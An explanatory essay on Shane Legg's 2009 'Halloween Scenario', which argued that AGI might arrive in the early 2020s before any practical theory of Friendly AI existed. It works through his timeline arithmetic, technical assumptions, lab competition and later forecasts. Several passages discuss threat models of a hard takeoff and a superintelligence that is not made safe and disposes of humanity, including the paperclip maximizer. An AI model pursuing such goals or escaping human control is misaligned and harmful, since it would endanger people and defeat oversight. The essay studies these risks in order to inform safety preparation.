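# Will AGI arrive too soon or too late? Shane Legg's timing argument and the case against it

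## What do "too soon" and "too late" mean for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and people disagree about whether it will arrive too soon or too late. Some fear that it will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Others think it is too remote to be worth preparing for, and still others think every year of delay means lost lives and wealth. In 2009, Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, pictured the early 2020s as a time when many groups would be close to AGI and none would have a practical theory of how to make it safe.

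Legg has worked on building AGI as well as forecasting it. In about 2001, while working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that human-level AI could come within a few decades. According to TIME, this led him to return to university. In 2003 he began a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, under the theorist Marcus Hutter, and his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize. He met Demis Hassabis while he was a postdoctoral researcher in London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was its chief scientist until 2023, when Google merged it with another Google lab to form Google DeepMind, where he is now Chief AGI Scientist. Since September 2026 he has also been a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind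 Institute*).

Legg, who warned about the timing of AGI, has spent sixteen years at DeepMind, a company that affects it. In a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcast host Patel asked him whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for AI's capabilities. Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought the company had sped up capabilities, though perhaps only a bit, since other groups would have soon made many of the same advances.

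### What counts as AGI

Legg also gave the field its name. In 2002 his former boss, Ben Goertzel, wanted a title for a book about the old goal of building thinking machines, as opposed to programs that only play poker or only read text aloud. Legg suggested adding the word "general" to "artificial intelligence". Neither knew that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Legg meant the term to name a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. Answering them required a definition of AGI, which he had not supplied.

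His thesis work contained one candidate, a mathematical measure that scores an agent by its average performance across every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. But how simple a task is depends on which abstract computer one uses as the reference, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Legg told Patel that this free choice led him back to human intelligence as the standard, because we know it is possible and powerful.

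Legg's scale has three levels, which he described to the mathematician Hannah Fry in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast.

The lowest level is minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. One of Legg's examples is learning a new job over a period of months, which the AI systems of late 2025 were poor at. Another is working out from a picture that a blue car is bigger than a red one, although the blue car looks smaller because it is further away.

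Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may examine the system's internals as well as question it. If they find no such task, the system is an AGI for practical purposes.

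Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including the most exceptional achievements, such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Most people could do neither, so people could build a minimal AGI that matches most humans without knowing how to build a machine that matches Einstein. Legg expects full AGI some years after minimal AGI.

Superintelligence goes further and means an AI far more capable than any human across most cognitive tasks. Legg admitted to Fry that every precise definition he had tried had serious problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote the following year, at least gives the idea a scale. It requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to be at least ten times faster. A suitable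 task would be to do in a year what an entire specialised research field does in a decade.

What a date for AGI means depends on these distinctions. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Legg told the *Financial Times* the same month that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. All three were well informed and looking at the same systems, and they may have disagreed only about what to call AGI. Forecasts can differ for the same reason. Legg has often heard people say that AGI is fifteen or twenty years off, asked what they mean by it, and in some cases found that he agrees with them about what will happen.

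Legg's own usage also varies somewhat. In the Fry interview, he says a system falls short of minimal AGI if it fails at a single thing people can typically do. Genewein and colleagues, a team that includes Legg, require only median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. In the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, Legg, Hassabis and their co-director James Manyika define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to full AGI. Legg's well-known forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 refers to minimal AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another team that includes Legg, write that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

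### Alignment and Friendly AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. This is a separate problem from making the system capable. In a conversation with Patel, Legg proposed that an AI facing a hard decision should, like a careful person, list its options, predict the consequences of each and judge them against a set of ethical principles before acting. To do this, it would need a good model of the world, sound reasoning and a deep understanding of ethics. Patel replied that a model trained on the whole of human writing will understand many systems of ethics, including Mao's. The hard part is making sure that the system acts on the principles its makers chose and not on others it understands equally well. Legg answered that people would have to specify the principles, question the system at length and keep checking its reasoning once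 it was in use. Much of the debate among safety researchers is about whether this can work when the system is cleverer than the people checking it.

In the 2000s the usual term was Friendly AI, which the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced. It meant an AI designed to stay safe for humanity however capable it becomes. Safety at any level of capability is a more demanding goal than much of what is now called alignment. A company can align a chatbot well enough to sell it without knowing whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence. When Legg complained in 2009 that there was no practical theory of Friendly AI, he was referring to this more demanding goal.

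### Timelines as probability distributions

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. It gives some probability to each future year, and often a little to AGI never arriving. People usually summarize this as one year, and there are at least three ways to choose it. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50%. The mean is the average of all the possible years, each weighted by its probability.

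The mean, median and mode of a symmetrical bell curve are the same. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are rarely symmetrical, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive much later than expected. The long right tail makes the median later than the mode, and the mean later still.

Legg's own forecast shows the effect. In 2011 he described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long right tail) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Those two numbers determine the rest of the curve once one chooses a starting point. Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17. For a log-normal curve with spread parameter σ, the ratio of mean to mode is e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.36. The median is the mode times e^(σ²), which is just under 16 years, or about 2027. The same forecast can therefore be reported as 2025, 2027 or 2028, depending on whether one gives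 the mode, median or mean. It also leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that AGI arrives after 2035, so the absence of AGI by then would not be strong evidence against the forecast. Legg made the point himself in 2023, when he predicted that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong, although he had only said 50%.

Mixing up these summaries causes confusion. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built around the group's modal year. When the group later released new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong, but concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. The median of a lopsided curve can fall later than its mode, so comparing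 the two can suggest a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed.

For this reason, some analysts advise against summarizing forecasts with a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reporting only the year with a 50% chance, because it hides both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. No expert answered a question about 2048 directly, but AI Impacts inferred from their other answers that the middle half of them put the chance of automation by that year between 1% and 60%. Genewein and colleagues add that when growth may be exponential or faster, small differences in assumptions lead to enormous differences in outcome, so a mean or median may be of little use for making decisions.

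### Too soon: a race between two dates

AGI comes "too soon" if it arrives before preparation for it is complete. Preparation means putting in place the safety methods, rules and institutions that are needed before AGI arrives. By this definition, AGI could arrive in good time in 2030 or too soon in 2060, depending on when preparation is complete. Slowing AGI's arrival or speeding up preparation would therefore improve the odds of being ready. Legg was comparing the same two dates when he told the *Financial Times*, in remarks Constantin reports, that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls.

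The date of readiness is as uncertain as the date of AGI, and far fewer people have tried to forecast it. Legg, one of the few, told TIME in 2023 that there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028. He has also given a 50% chance of AGI by the same year. If the two dates are independent, there is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that by 2028 AGI has arrived without a solution, and a 35% chance (0.5 × 0.7) of the reverse. In the other half of cases, both have happened or neither has, and we can't tell from these figures which comes first. The probability of "too soon" could therefore be anything from 15% to 65%, even though Legg's forecasts make a solution by 2028 more likely than AGI.

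The two dates probably also affect each other. More capable AI can help with safety research, which would bring the dates closer together, whereas a commercial race could bring AGI forward and leave less time for caution. Legg's 70% was for alignment alone. In the interview with Fry, he said his main concern had become everything else, meaning how an economy works when people no longer earn a living from their labour, what happens to law and education, and whether such machines are conscious. He had told the heads of leading British universities that every department should be studying what AGI means for its subject, and he thought far too few people were doing so.

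Preparation is "complete" when the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and people will disagree about where that point lies. Legg compares AI to surgery, where no honest surgeon promises that an operation is 100% safe. What counts as complete also depends on the level of AGI. Controls that suffice for a machine about as capable as a typical office worker may be useless against a superintelligence, so there may be several deadlines, with the hardest one last.

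### Two meanings of "too late"

The phrase "too late" gets attached to two claims that have little to do with each other.

One view is that AGI is too far off for safety work to be worth doing now. Someone may hold this view because they think preparation will take ten years and AGI fifty, or because they think nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is still unknown. They need not think that the delay is bad or that AGI would be safe. They would have researchers work on something else for now.

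The other claim is that lives and benefits are lost for each year that AGI arrives later than it could have. If AGI would bring new medicines, people are dying now of diseases that it would have cured. This claim implies nothing about how far off AGI is, since even a person who expects it in two years can regret the wait. It also doesn't imply that safety work is a waste, since a disaster would destroy the benefits that people are waiting for.

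Legg has to grant that waiting for AGI does some harm, because he thinks it could bring about a "golden age" of new technologies, medicines and wealth. But he has never accepted that it was too distant to prepare for, and he has thought since about 2001 that it was likely to come within a few decades. These are separate judgements, and a sceptic who expects AGI in 2100, and expects it to do little good, would reverse both. Someone can also consistently believe that lives are lost with every year of waiting and that AGI is still on course to arrive too soon. Anyone who believes both has to ask how many years of waiting the extra safety is worth.

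## What did Shane Legg argue in 2009?

On the last slide of a talk in London on 31 October 2009, Legg described how AGI could arrive too soon. He called the slide "the Halloween Scenario". Legg was then working at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London. He spoke to about fifty people at a meeting of UKH+, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. The futurist David Wood (2009) wrote up the scenario two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

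Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop, AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some of them would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day. The problem, he argued, was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

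### The three assumptions

A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times that. Wood thought the petaflop desktop was a modest extrapolation that few people would dispute. Five weeks after the talk, Legg gave the numbers behind it in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He reported that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already manage about 10^13 operations per second. To reach a petaflop by 2021, it would have to become a hundred times faster in twelve years, doubling in speed roughly every 22 months. A 20-petaflop supercomputer was due in little more than a year, and IBM was discussing how to build an exaflop machine for about 2019.

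Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would make that search easier, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms. He had read that graphics cards trained large deep belief networks around a hundred times faster than ordinary processors.

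A deep belief network is a neural network with many layers, which researchers train one at a time on unlabelled data. The first layer learns simple patterns in, say, the pixels of an image, and each later layer learns patterns in the output of the one before. The network is built from restricted Boltzmann machines, each of which has a set of visible units for the data and a set of hidden units for the patterns. Connections run only between the two sets, which makes the machine much easier to train. Researchers could already train such networks in 2009, so the slide's wording, at least as Wood gives it, is a little odd. Legg explained the idea more clearly in his December post, where he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and related methods would be good enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, which handles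 much of perception, language and planning.

Wood wrote that the first thirty or so slides supported this assumption, but the evidence he cites from them concerns a different kind of algorithm, MC-AIXI. According to a notice of the talk on the events site Upcoming (2009), Legg planned to approach the subject through two pieces of theory. The first was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and adds up the weighted predictions. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. The second was AIXI, devised by Legg's PhD supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses the same weighted programs to predict the results of its own actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

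No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. MC-AIXI is an approximation that a computer can run. It samples possible futures at random (the "MC" stands for Monte Carlo) instead of examining them all, and it considers only a limited class of programs.

By October 2009 MC-AIXI could learn to solve simple prediction problems and to play noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock and simple computer games such as Pac-Man. It could navigate mazes where it saw only its immediate surroundings. It could also handle several "Tiger" games, in which an agent typically must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger, and can first listen for an unreliable clue. Its developers had not programmed it to play any of these games well. They were also teaching it draughts and planned to try chess next.

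These results show that a single algorithm can learn many different tasks from experience, but the tasks were tiny. Noughts and crosses has fewer than six thousand legal positions, so success at it is weak evidence that the same method would work on anything as complicated as a job. MC-AIXI was also neither brain-like nor a deep belief network. The games therefore give some support to the general idea of AGI but very little to the assumption on the slide. The restricted Boltzmann machines that Legg discussed later in the talk were more relevant to that assumption.

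The third assumption was about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Legg thought the brain used a form of it called temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ, which is at most one, discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for s. Peter Dayan, Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby Unit, had worked on how this kind of learning relates to dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells.

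Legg told his audience that the field was moving very quickly. With new genetically modified mice, researchers could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off to find out what each part did. He had asked specialists whether they would have a good understanding of the system before 2020, and they typically said they should have one well before then and already had a decent outline. In the December post he wrote that many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, yet the brain relies on it, so it can evidently be part of a working design. He explained that each such hint narrows the range of designs AI researchers have to search.

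The specialists were judging progress in their own field, which may have made them optimistic. Reward learning was also the easier half of the problem. Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". He found it hard to tell how much real progress neuroscientists were making on it, and expected their work to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. His argument therefore relied on machine learning to supply what neuroscience could not, and he said this was a guess.

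After reading *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, who was then writing about the risks of AI, asked Legg why he was so confident when equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and trends in computing. Those he had asked roughly agreed with him, although he admitted that they might be a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, and added that cognitive science, Tenenbaum's field, was unlikely to help much with building AGI. This was a weak reason to set aside a serious expert's disagreement. Wood was less sure by early 2010. He wrote that neither Moore's law nor any roadmap he knew of could show when software would reach human level, so people were left comparing intuitions (Wood,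 2010).

### The argument step by step

The slide leaves out several premises. With these filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. By the early 2020s desktop computers will run at about a petaflop and the largest supercomputers at about an exaflop.
2. By then researchers will have learning algorithms that can stand in for the cortex, and will know roughly how the brain learns from reward.
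3. Many groups will therefore be building brain-like AGI.
4. Some will get promising results, which will win them time on the largest supercomputers.
5. A program that is almost at human level on a petaflop machine may become superintelligent on an exaflop one. (Wood adds this in his commentary.)
6. Nobody will have a practical theory of how to keep such a system safe.
7. At least one group will go ahead anyway. (Unstated.)
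8. A superintelligence that nobody has made safe could be disastrous for humanity. (Unstated.)
9. The early 2020s will therefore bring a serious risk of disaster.

Legg's three technical assumptions describe one route to AGI, and the danger would be the same if researchers got there by another. A group could use a design that isn't based on the brain, or make up for a poor understanding of reward learning with more computing power. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on all three assumptions being true. The chance of that would be only about 51% if each independently had an 80% chance.

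Legg argued that there would be no theory of Friendly AI because the people working on one did not expect significant progress in time. He was no more hopeful about his own efforts. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated interview with Jonathan Despres, he said that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but that the problem was very tricky, "so unfortunately I'm not expecting much." He also said that he would most love to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world much better. His pessimism was reasonable for a field with very few people and little money, but it was a weaker guide to what a larger field might do, and a decade was long enough for the field to grow.

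A theory alone would not have been enough either. Wood says the Friendly AI programme aimed to produce a framework that all AI research would eventually have to adopt. If researchers had finished it by 2020 but half the groups building AGI had ignored it, the danger would have remained.

Some of Wood's readers doubted that a superintelligence would be dangerous. One had noticed that more intelligent people normally behave better, and expected a superintelligent machine to regard humans as its stupid parents and be reluctant to kill them. Another reader referred him to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything people value. The second reader had the stronger argument, because any link between intelligence and kindness in people holds among creatures with a shared evolutionary history and similar emotions, and a machine need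 not have either.

### Does the danger depend on a sudden jump?

Wood thought that superintelligence "might suddenly come into being" when someone moved an almost human-level program from a petaflop computer to an exaflop one. The program would then have a thousand times as much computing power, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every 22 months, desktop computers would take about eighteen years to make the same gain.

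It isn't obvious how much more intelligent an AGI would become with a thousand times more computing power. In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg about rapid self-improvement. He said he expected the people who understood a human-level AGI to scale it up to something significantly superhuman before it began to improve itself. He didn't claim to know what would happen next. It "could be very fast, could be impossible", he said, because even the best possible algorithm might gain less and less from each addition of computing power.

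The timing problem would exist even without a sudden jump. If AI climbed from somewhat below human level to far above it over ten years, while rival groups kept building and nobody learned how to control the results, AGI would still arrive before people were ready. A slow climb would improve the odds of being ready, because people would get warnings and a chance to learn from failures. With a sudden jump, they might have to get everything right on the first attempt.

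The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI, made a stronger claim, and its argument did rely on a jump. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Legg's former boss Ben Goertzel complained that nobody had set the argument out clearly, and tried to do so himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably undergo a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability. The argument also holds that human values are complex and fragile and that most possible minds don't fit them, so the resulting superintelligence probably won't keep humans around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept the premises. Someone who agrees with Goertzel can still worry about Legg's scenario, because Legg's argument requires only a substantial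 chance of disaster.

### Complete theory or adequate methods?

How much safety work is enough depends partly on the same disagreement. Friendly AI is a demanding standard, so Legg's prediction that no practical theory of it would exist was fairly safe. But many engineers make dangerous things acceptably safe without a complete theory. If partial methods are enough for AGI too, people could be ready for it without a theory of Friendly AI.

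Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that developers probably could not guarantee a good outcome but could make one more likely, so they had options besides holding back AGI or plunging ahead recklessly. The essay *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* illustrates a similar idea with made-up numbers. The Singularity Institute's approach might have a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while a more modest approach might have a 40% chance of achieving measures that are 40% likely to work. On these numbers, the modest approach is better because it gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome (0.4 × 0.4).

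The comparison changes if an early AGI is certain to jump suddenly in intelligence. Methods that work on a roughly human-level system might then be useless within days, and the 40% would fall towards zero. Legg accepts that researchers in that case would have no choice but to attempt the complete solution. People who expect a gradual rise can reasonably settle for methods that they improve as they go, at least while they can still test each system before building the next.

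Legg later proposed a standard well short of a proof. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) suggested that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical and as aligned with human values as a competent, highly ethical person, although he thought people should aim higher. The 2009 scenario is most convincing if "no practical theory" means that nobody has adequate methods of any kind, but Wood's account doesn't show that Legg argued for that broader claim.

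### What the argument assumes about competition

Legg's argument depends on groups building AGI before they know how to make it safe, because if they all waited, AGI would not arrive too soon, however fast the technology moved. The later essay *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes him as writing in 2009 that, because of greed, wishful thinking and ignorance, "in general safety will come second to progress". He expected the "post human period" to begin shortly afterwards.

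His prediction that many groups would be working on AGI adds to the problem. If ten groups can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one will probably go ahead, even if most are careful. In practice the decisions would not be independent. A shared rule could lead them all to wait, while the fear of losing could make even a careful group hurry.

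Legg's scenario assumes there is no such rule. This was a fair description of 2009, when hardly anyone in government was thinking about AGI, but nothing about computers or the brain made it inevitable. People had more power to change this step than any other in the argument.

### What to do about it

Wood considered two responses. One was to shift effort from other AGI research, such as MC-AIXI, into Friendly AI. He thought this would be very hard because researchers were working independently in many parts of the world. The other was to look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which would give Friendly AI more time. He called this "a reckless course of action" because the field seemed to be moving so fast. He was right not to treat wanting more time as a reason to expect it. Legg also avoided this mistake, keeping his own forecast even though he hoped that Tenenbaum was right.

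One of Wood's readers wrote that people could probably make AI friendly only once they understood AGI. That might be too late, the reader added, unless they could somehow restrict the AGI to the goal of creating Friendly AI.

Legg had already made his own proposal in August 2009, in a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He criticised what he took to be the Singularity Institute's view, that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He thought that betting everything on one highly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He wanted an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and replacing those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. General safety work would continue in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design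 as safe as possible.

This plan addresses the timing problem in two ways. It puts people who care about safety close to the team most likely to succeed, which a separate institute might be unable to influence. It also postpones most of the safety work until there is a real design to study, which fit Legg's belief that nobody could say much about the safety of a machine before knowing how it worked.

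But Legg's plan can work only if the leading design can be made safe before it becomes dangerous. The Halloween scenario gives reason to doubt this, because if a promising program could become superintelligent as soon as its owners got time on a supercomputer, danger might follow "serious progress" within months. The plan therefore needs either a slower rise than Wood described or enough background work to make the final effort short. The funder would also need to have backed the right team and to recognise serious progress.

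Yudkowsky doubted that safety could be added late. In a conversation about his institute's strategy, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the brink of disaster with results that would make its AI safe. The essay *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* gives one reason for such doubts. It is easy to persuade researchers to say they are concerned about safety, but much harder to persuade them to abandon an excellent idea and start again. If nobody could make the leading design safe, Legg's organisation would have to ask its most successful team to abandon that design and start again.

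A funder has more leverage over a team than an outsider who can only offer theorems, because it can threaten to withdraw its money. But that threat is weakest when it matters most, since a team close to AGI could easily find other backers. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagines a $15 million investment in Vicarious, an AI start-up, setting off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with a third of that money going to basic work on AGI. That third would fund about 1,500 person-years of research, and any project that could show something like progress would easily attract money for more. By paying several teams to compete, Legg's organisation could have brought AGI closer as well as making it safer. The plan would have helped only if the gain in safety outweighed the harm from AGI arriving sooner.

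Legg went on to co-found DeepMind instead of setting up a fund for many teams, and he brought his concerns with him. According to TIME, he talked openly to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it might be, and watched how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future.

### Legg's answers in 2011

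Legg was more specific about the risk in 2011, when he answered emailed questions from someone asking experts about the dangers of AI. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century". An engineered pathogen came a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg said that it depended on the definitions, since he thought humans would probably die out eventually and technology would probably play a part. For extinction within a year or so of something like human-level AI, he offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This range assumes that developers had done the job badly, so his overall forecast of extinction from AI would also depend on how likely he thought that was. He considered prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because he thought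 a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

He also thought that reducing the risk required "much more" money, the second-highest of five possible answers. But he thought extra money might achieve little or even make things worse, because the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the serious study of AGI risk to remain a fringe activity until people began to believe that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

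Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could start some kind of arms race. *Will AGI surprise the world?* argues that policy-makers and industry leaders will generally see AGI coming, but that arms races will stop them from coordinating well enough to ensure a good outcome. If both are right, the time for preparation is shorter than the time until AGI, because few people will prepare while AGI looks remote, and once it looks close they will be competing to build it.

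## How well has Legg's forecast held up?

Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AGI for 2025 for about ten years before he turned the date into a probability distribution. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. He later described the curve as log-normal. He explained that the mean was later than his usual date because he gave some probability to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

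By Legg's own standard, AGI had not arrived by early December 2026. His curve gave almost exactly even odds that it would have by then, so its absence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. But we can already check whether his numbers are consistent with each other, whether the technology developed as he expected, and how he changed his estimate as the date approached.

### The arithmetic of the 2009 curve

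Legg published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* on 7 December 2009, when the mode of his forecast was about 15 years away and the mean about 18. The ratio of mean to mode is e^(1.5σ²), and setting it equal to 18/15 gives a σ of about 0.35, almost the same as counting from 2011. The median is 15 × e^(σ²), or 16.9 years after publication, in November 2026.

Under Legg's forecast, the chance that AGI arrives within t years of the start of 2010 is Φ((ln t − 2.83)/0.349), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 2.83 is the logarithm of the median and 0.349 is σ. This gives a chance of about 6.5% by the start of 2020 (t = 10) and 68% by the start of 2030 (t = 20).

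Legg's 90% interval runs from 2018 to 2036. The usual method, which leaves 5% of the probability on each side, gives 9.5 to 30.1 years on this curve, or about mid-2019 to the start of 2040. Legg probably used the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability instead. Because the curve is lopsided, this interval leaves out more of the long right tail and less of the left. It runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, close to what he reported. His figures therefore fit together reasonably well, as long as 2036 is not read as the year by which he was 95% sure AGI would arrive.

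The curve also implies how his forecast should have changed as time passed without AGI. It gives a probability of just over 50% that AGI arrives by December 2026, and a little over 57% that it arrives by the start of 2028. If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, the chance that it arrives before 2028 is therefore about 0.07/0.50, or 14%. Anyone who now gives a much higher figure must be relying on something learned since 2009.

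### A second set of numbers in 2011

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

These numbers imply a much wider curve than the one from 2009, which gave less than 2% by 2018 and less than 1% after 2050. The three dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011, and they fit a log-normal curve quite well, with σ between 0.65 and 0.7, about twice the earlier value. Yet on 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, with the same mode and mean.

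He may have given the interviewer quick round numbers, or he may have been less sure than his blog suggested. Either way, his central date changed much less than the range around it. His present confidence is harder to derive from the wider curve, which gives only about a 7% chance of AGI before 2028 if there is none by December 2026.

### What happened to the technical assumptions

In his 2009 argument, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s there would be petaflop desktop computers, powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks, and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward.

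Legg's hardware forecast was close, though how close depends on the arithmetic precision used to measure speed. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500 ranking in November 2020 at 4.4 × 10^17, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, passed 10^18 in May 2022. The forecast was off by about two years, which is a small error for one made more than a decade earlier.

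Desktop computers fell further short. Legg's starting point was a PC with two high-end graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end card from October 2022, has a peak speed of about 8.3 × 10^13 single-precision operations per second, so two of them reach only about a sixth of a petaflop. At 16-bit precision, which researchers learned to use for neural networks, the same pair reaches up to about two-thirds of a petaflop. Wood had thought this the safest of the three assumptions, and it turned out to be roughly true for AI, but only because of the lower precision.

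The same change made Legg's bolder prediction of 10^20 operations per second before 2030 come true. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, the fastest machine in November 2025 reached only 1.8 × 10^18. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia processors, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, for a combined peak of about 10^20.

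Legg was less accurate in expecting algorithms, rather than computing power, to be the bottleneck. Researchers did find better algorithms, but much of the progress since then has come from training them on far more powerful machines.

Legg was broadly right about the algorithms but wrong about the specific methods. He named deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis as methods that might let researchers build a substitute for the cortex within ten years. None of them became the basis of today's leading systems. Researchers largely stopped training networks one layer at a time, as they had with deep belief networks, once they could train all the layers together. Most language models now use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. But Legg also predicted that many-layered networks would learn to model sequences well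 enough to support general intelligence, a much less common view in 2009 than it is now. Large language models are many-layered networks that model sequences of words. At the end of 2019, when his ten years were up, it was still too early to say that such a network could fill the role of the cortex.

Legg reported evidence for three versions of temporal difference learning in the brain, which differ in how the learner values its possible actions. He expected the picture to clear up "in the next year or so", but the debate lasted longer. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine cells in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, and together represent a range of possible rewards instead of one average. Two years later, another group used experiments on mice to argue for a different theory, that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its cause.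 Neuroscientists know much more than they did in 2009, but they still disagree about what the dopamine signal means.

Reinforcement learning became one of the main ways to improve language models, although people had told Legg that it had nothing to do with AGI. He was right that it would be important, but AI researchers improved the models without waiting for a settled theory of how the brain implements it.

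### The proto-AGI prediction

Legg added a shorter-range prediction on the last day of 2011. He expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of them learned, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, researchers had built learning systems with each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one machine. DeepMind came closest in May 2022, when it announced Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of 604 tasks. But it did not process sound, and it often needed further training on examples to do a new task.

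Legg's prediction was therefore at least two years early, even on a generous reading. He predicted what people would see, so it still counts as early even though a determined team might have built something similar in 2019 if one had tried hard enough. Gato also came from the company Legg had co-founded, so he was partly forecasting his colleagues' work.

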